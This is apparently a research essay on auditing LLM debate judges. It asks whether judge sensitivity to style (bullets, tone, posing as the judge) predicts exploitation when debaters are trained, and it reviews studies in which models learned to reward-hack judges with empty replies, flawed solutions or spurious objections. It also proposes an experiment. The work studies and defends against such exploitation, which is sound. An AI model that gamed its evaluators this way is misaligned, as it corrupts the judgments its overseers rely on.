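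Real debaters have to guess how much each style will help. If a debater's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, it gains half as much as it would with perfect predictions, or about 3.7 points. That is still nearly twice the margin, even though every style it uses would pass the audit. A debater that can show the judge several drafts and submit the most successful one doesn't need to predict anything. To detect this danger, the auditor has to estimate how much each style's effect varies between debates. The amount by which the flip rate exceeds the repeat baseline helps to show this variation.

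Combining styles can also take a debater past the margin. Ten styles that each raise a 50% chance of winning to 51.5% would together raise it to about 65% if their effects add up in log-odds, which they may not. Bullets and headings might affect the judge in the same way, so using both is no better than using one, or a formal tone might work only when the speech also cites sources. Testing every combination of ten styles would require 1,024 versions of each speech. It is more practical to test a few combinations that a debater would plausibly use, including one with all the styles that helped on their own.

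### When both debaters can use the same style

A developer may reply that none of this matters much in a debate, because the opponent can use the same styles. Suppose the judge picks whichever side is ahead on a scale that adds up arguments and style:

> A's lead = (A's arguments − B's arguments) + (A's style − B's style)

If both sides use the same style equally well, and it helps them equally, the second bracket is zero and the arguments decide the debate. Training against an opponent that learns the same stylistic tricks can therefore keep the judge's bias from affecting the verdict.

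Even when both debaters use a style the judge favors, each has a reason to keep using it. If bullets add 4 percentage points to a debater's chance of winning whatever its opponent does, a debater that drops them loses those 4 points. Both debaters therefore learn to use bullets, and neither wins more often. This means a win rate that stays near 50% is no evidence against the debaters exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues avoided relying on this number by matching solvers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier or later stages. The solver kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. These matches show whether a debater has become better at winning, but not whether it won through arguments or style.

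The effects may also cancel on average but not in each debate. Suppose the correct side's arguments put it 1 point ahead in half of all debates and 5 points ahead in the other half. Both debaters know the same styles, but in each debate one side happens to use them better and gains 2 points. Each side gains these points equally often. The correct side still wins every debate where its arguments put it 5 points ahead. In the close debates, the side with the better style always wins, so the correct side wins only half of them. The judge's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, although style favors neither side on average.

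Debaters often have unequal opportunities. Kenton and colleagues' critic could read the solution before attacking it, while the solver had to prepare for any attack the critic might choose. This may have helped the critic dominate the runs without word limits. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, similarly found that in debates on 145 subjective questions, the second debater won significantly more often than the first when it could read its opponent's argument before replying in each round.

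Their study also suggests that two copies of one model are not always evenly matched. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those against the debater's own view as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. If models tend to believe true claims, their greater persuasiveness on positions they favour would help the correct side. The study can't confirm this because its questions had no agreed answers.

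Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions by the same model and rewarding the one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. The reply about symmetry would suggest that the judge was protected, because both solutions could use any style. But neither solution answered the other, so the protection in debate seems to depend on an opponent that can point out errors, and not just on giving both sides the same options.

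### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit first

The most direct evidence that an audit can predict the results of training comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small language model to answer mathematics problems. Another model judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, but sometimes accepted replies that contained no solution. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of such replies and asked which one the model would exploit first.

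A pattern can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the combination exposure:

> exposure = how often the starting model produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

The expected number of rewarded uses of a pattern per training step is the fraction of answers that contain it, times the judge's acceptance rate, times the 256 answers in each step. In one run, the starting model produced one pattern in 2.13% of its answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, which gives 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewarded uses per step. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the model produced it in only 0.59% of its answers, for about 1.4 rewarded uses per step. The model exploited the more common pattern first, although the judge was better at rejecting it.

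Lyu and colleagues conducted 36 main training runs with seven judges, and a pattern became established in 12 of the runs. They compared exposure with simpler predictors using AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor, measured before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern top | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
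|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's error rate on the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the starting model's answers | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5. Across judges, higher accuracy went with slightly more exploitation, though the core runs included only four judges. Accuracy is also a single figure for each judge, so it can't rank the patterns within a run. The error rate on specific patterns was a much better predictor, with an AUROC close to that of exposure. Exposure's main advantage was in predicting which of several accepted patterns would come first.

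The perfect score is weaker evidence than 12 independent successes would be, because the 12 runs began from only three starting models. Lyu and colleagues tested six more runs, each with its own starting model. For each run, they chose two patterns so that exposure favoured one while either the error rate or the frequency favoured the other. They recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take hold first in all six runs. It also predicted roughly when that pattern would take hold, though each did so somewhat earlier than the central estimate.

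### Why the first exploit may not be the last

The training method rewards an answer for scoring above the average of several answers to the same problem. At the start, the judges in the six extra runs accepted about 22% of all answers, so patterns with acceptance rates of 61% and 90% both had a large advantage. The 61% pattern spread first because it was more common and so was rewarded more often. Once it made up most of the answers, the average acceptance rate rose towards 61%, and it lost most of its advantage. The 90% pattern would still be 29 points above an average of 61%.

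Such a takeover occurred in three of the four runs in which the first pattern had the lower acceptance rate. In those three runs, the second pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training had been low. In the fourth run, the model had stopped producing the second pattern by then, so training could not reward it. Exposure is measured on the starting model, but training changes both how often the model uses each pattern and the average that each pattern must exceed.

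An auditor could adapt the idea to debate by taking the rate at which untrained debaters use a style and multiplying it by the style's verdict shift. Suppose bullets appear in 20% of speeches and add 1.5 percentage points to the chance of winning, while posing as the judge appears in 0.1% and adds 25. The products are 0.3 and 0.025, so bullets should spread first. Once every speech has bullets, they no longer give either side an advantage, but posing as the judge would still add 25 points whenever a debater tried it. A style with a low product will therefore probably not spread early, but it could still do harm in a long training run.

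Question difficulty also matters. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems, where an accepted trick competes with many correct answers. On hard problems, the trick was often the only rewarded answer in its group, and each success had about 2.6 times as much influence on training. An audit that uses only questions the debaters can answer well may therefore make a judge look safer than it will be on harder ones.

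Their experiment is still very different from debate. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, training lasted 300 steps, no opponent criticized the answers, and every problem had a whole-number answer. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of them beforehand, and the three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. In the main runs, planted replies made up about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the model, though 3% to 3.8% was enough in the six extra runs. An empty reply is much easier to classify than an argument whose tone makes it slightly more convincing. The results support measuring what debaters actually write alongside what the judge rewards, but they don't show how large a verdict shift is safe.

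### Does a stronger judge help?

Developers can choose a more capable judge as well as a less biased one. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether a judge's resistance depends on its own ability or on how far it exceeds the model in training. The experiment used grade-school mathematics problems and paired two small models in training with eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges did not see a reference answer, unlike those in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues.

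Wang measured each judge's ability before training by how well its scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. Training then increased the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted. Judges with higher initial ability accepted fewer wrong answers after training. The rank correlation between initial ability and the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance counted against the idea that the gap between judge and model determines how soon the judge is exploited. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained against a judge about six times its size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against a judge about five times its size. The first judge had the larger lead over its model in both size and measured skill, but it reached the main exploitation threshold 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations were too few to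 separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the debaters.

The finding that better judges resisted more seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' AUROC of 0.379 for accuracy. The kind of exploit may explain the difference. Wang's models mostly learned to write fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, such as one that was correct until its last line gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A judge good at finding mistakes in ordinary answers should also catch more of these. The empty replies that Lyu and colleagues planted were unlike ordinary answers, so accuracy on ordinary answers would be little help in predicting whether a judge catches them. An optimized debater could learn both kinds of exploit, so the auditor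 needs to measure responsiveness to content as well as sensitivity to style.

A judge's size alone does not reliably predict how well it resists trained debaters. Within each model family, the larger judge resisted better, but judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they had initially rejected once the debaters were trained, depending on the family.

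Wang also looked for a better predictor than initial ability. One measure, based on how steeply the chance of a correct answer rose with the judge's score, had a correlation of 0.95 with the depth of exploitation in the first eight combinations, compared with 0.76 for initial ability. Wang then recorded predictions for three new judges. The new measure ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while initial ability ranked all three correctly. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of three judges is correct one time in six, but it is a reason for caution about audit scores selected because they fitted past training runs.

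### Sensitivity, reliability and guarantees

A developer could use an audit to choose between judges without needing correct answers if judges that react more to style also make more mistakes. *VoirDire* provides some evidence that they do. It compares how much each judge's scores changed after rewrites with how closely its original scores followed the correct ratings or labels. More sensitive judges tended to be less reliable, though the strength of the relationship varied between datasets.

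Part of the relationship may be due to noise, because an erratic judge will seem to react to rewrites and will also agree less with the correct labels. *VoirDire* acknowledges that its measure combines noise with sensitivity to style. Subtracting the variation in a judge's output when it sees the same input repeatedly would show how much of the pattern comes from style. The comparison also uses ordinary answers, and a judge that is reliable on those may still have a rare weakness that a debater would learn to exploit in training.

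Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a prediction. Their method measures how much a judge's scores respond to chosen perturbations, pulls the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. Write M(D) for the resulting scores on a fixed set of answers and M(D′) for the scores after a random perturbation. The method ensures that

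> chance that M(D) and M(D′) differ by more than τ ≤ δ

for a tolerance τ and a failure rate δ that the user sets. In tests with four judges on 500 difficult chatbot queries, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

The guarantee is narrower than the title suggests, because it holds only for one set of answers and for perturbations drawn at random from the source the user measured, plus any unmeasured biases whose effects are no larger. Feuer and colleagues chose an average guarantee because protecting against the worst possible perturbation would require too much caution to be practical. But a debater in training does not pick its style at random, so if the limit fails for 1% of perturbations, the debater can learn to use those every time.

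The added noise would not stop a debater from learning a biased style either. The noise averages zero, so if bullet points raise a score by 0.3 points without it, they still raise the score by 0.3 on average with it, and training averages over thousands of attempts. Moving the scores closer together reduces that 0.3-point gain, but it reduces the reward for a better argument in the same proportion.

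### Testing styles that the judge has not trained on

The choice of perturbations matters more when a judge is trained on counterfactual pairs. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrote chatbot answers to be longer or shorter while keeping their meaning. They classed a comparison as biased if more than half of these rewrites reversed the original preference, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 comparisons. They then trained a reward model on the rewrites that caused reversals, together with answers of similar length but worse content.

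This is a sensible way to build training data, but repeating the same diagnosis would be a weak audit of the new model. The model could learn to recognise one rewriter's filler phrases and still prefer answers that are long for other reasons. An auditor should use a different rewriter, other ways of adding length, and styles absent from the training data. If a shift of 6 points falls to 0.5 on the trained perturbations but only to 4 on new ones, the 4-point shift is the better guide to what a debater could find.

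Kim and colleagues did include an independent test. They took human comparisons of chatbot answers in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, and measured how often the reward model's scores matched the human choice. The original model's scores matched 24.9% of the time, and one retrained model's matched 49.3% of the time. The bias toward longer answers had largely gone, but the retrained model's accuracy was close to chance both on these pairs and on a broader benchmark, where it was 50.6%.

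Kim and colleagues then trained chatbots against the reward models. The chatbot trained against the original model wrote answers with an average length of 2,048 and had a length-corrected win rate of 19.0% against a reference chatbot. With the retrained reward model, the average length fell to 1,118 and the win rate rose to 37.2%. The reduction in length bias seen in the tests therefore carried over to training.

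Their results also show that the tests revealed little about the quality of the trained chatbots. A reward model built with an earlier debiasing method, ODIN, scored 46.3% on the pairs with short preferred answers and 49.6% on the broader benchmark, close to the retrained model's 49.3% and 50.6%. Training against ODIN produced answers of similar length, but the resulting chatbot won only 12.2% of its comparisons. The two test scores gave no reason to expect such a large difference.

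### What happens when debaters improve

The best-known evidence for optimizing debaters is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without changing the models' weights, and their judges became more accurate. An attempt to train debaters in 2023 had produced no significant gain in judge accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported one for debaters trained against copies of themselves. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, the researchers also trained the judge to be calibrated. In earlier work, an AI judge had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time.

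These results are a real objection to the pessimistic view that any remaining bias will ruin training. An optimized debater can win by finding better arguments, and if that is easier than exploiting style, the judge benefits. But accuracy measures only the net result. If better arguments raise accuracy by 10 points and exploiting style lowers it by 4, the judge becomes 6 points more accurate, though the audit may have correctly predicted the 4-point loss. The balance could also change later in training, once the debaters have found most of the good arguments.

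More recent training experiments have had mixed results. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, the accuracy lasted with a critic and declined without one. Kenton and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) studied a related game in which one agent argues for a claim and another estimates whether it is true. The trained agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or gave it no useful information.

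How a judge uses criticism may help explain the difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, in tests on code and logic problems, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at assessing an answer and the judge treated objections as claims to check. It helped less when the judge accepted objections on the critic's authority. Such a judge would probably also be more sensitive to a confident tone, but the tests did not measure this.

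None of these studies audited a debiased debate judge for sensitivity to presentation and then trained debaters against it. The claim that a small verdict shift predicts safe training therefore has only indirect support.

### An experiment that would test the prediction

A direct test would start with judges that differ in sensitivity but have similar abilities. Researchers could prepare eight language models in three versions each: without debiasing, with an instruction to ignore style, and with training on counterfactual pairs. Comparing versions of the same model would help separate the effect of sensitivity from that of general ability, which Wang's 12 combinations could not do. To be significant at the 5% level, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 with 12 independent judges and about 0.41 with 24, although versions of the same model are not fully independent.

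Before any training, the researchers would audit all 24 judges and record, for each one, how much accuracy they expect it to lose and which style they expect to spread first. The audit should measure the average and largest verdict shifts, how much the effects vary between debates, content responsiveness, and how often untrained debaters use each style. The researchers should also record predictions based on simpler measures, such as the judge's accuracy on ordinary debates. If the audit predicts no better than accuracy alone, it would not be worth running for this purpose.

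They would then train debaters from the same starting model against each judge, at least three times per judge, with the same word limits and number of steps. The judges would stay fixed. Both sides have to learn together, because Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not train was no better than having no critic. Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, with 36 runs of a small model, took about 175 hours on a single graphics processor. The 72 runs proposed here would need far more computing with capable debaters.

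A first stage that needs less compute than a full training run could use best-of-N selection, in which a debater writes several speeches and submits the one that does best with the judge. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that choosing from ten speeches was sometimes enough to reveal exploitation of the judge. Judges that fail this stage would not need the full training run, though judges that pass might still fail later.

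Every question needs a correct answer that is hidden from the judge and not used to set the reward. Throughout training, the researchers would compare the judge's verdicts with these answers on questions that the debaters do not train on. They should also run a second version in which the correct answers do set the reward. In Wang's experiment, such a reward improved the larger model by 5.4 points but did not detectably improve the smaller one, so the smaller model's failure to improve under the AI judges could not be attributed to the judges.

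The judge's accuracy might fall because the debaters learned to make false claims, so a fall would not by itself confirm the results of a presentation audit. To separate this cause from presentation, the researchers could rewrite the trained debaters' speeches in a plain style, have people check that the arguments are unchanged, and show the judge the plain versions. If accuracy had fallen from 75% to 65% during training and the plain versions raised it to 72%, presentation would account for 7 of the 10 points lost.

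The researchers could also forbid the style they expect to spread first and see whether the next one on their list replaces it. Lyu and colleagues did this in four runs by automatically rejecting one pattern. Their recorded predictions of which pattern would be exploited first were right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than an ordinary answer (30% against 26%), and the pattern never spread. This suggests ranking debate styles by how much they raise a debater's usual chance of winning, rather than by how often speeches that use them win.
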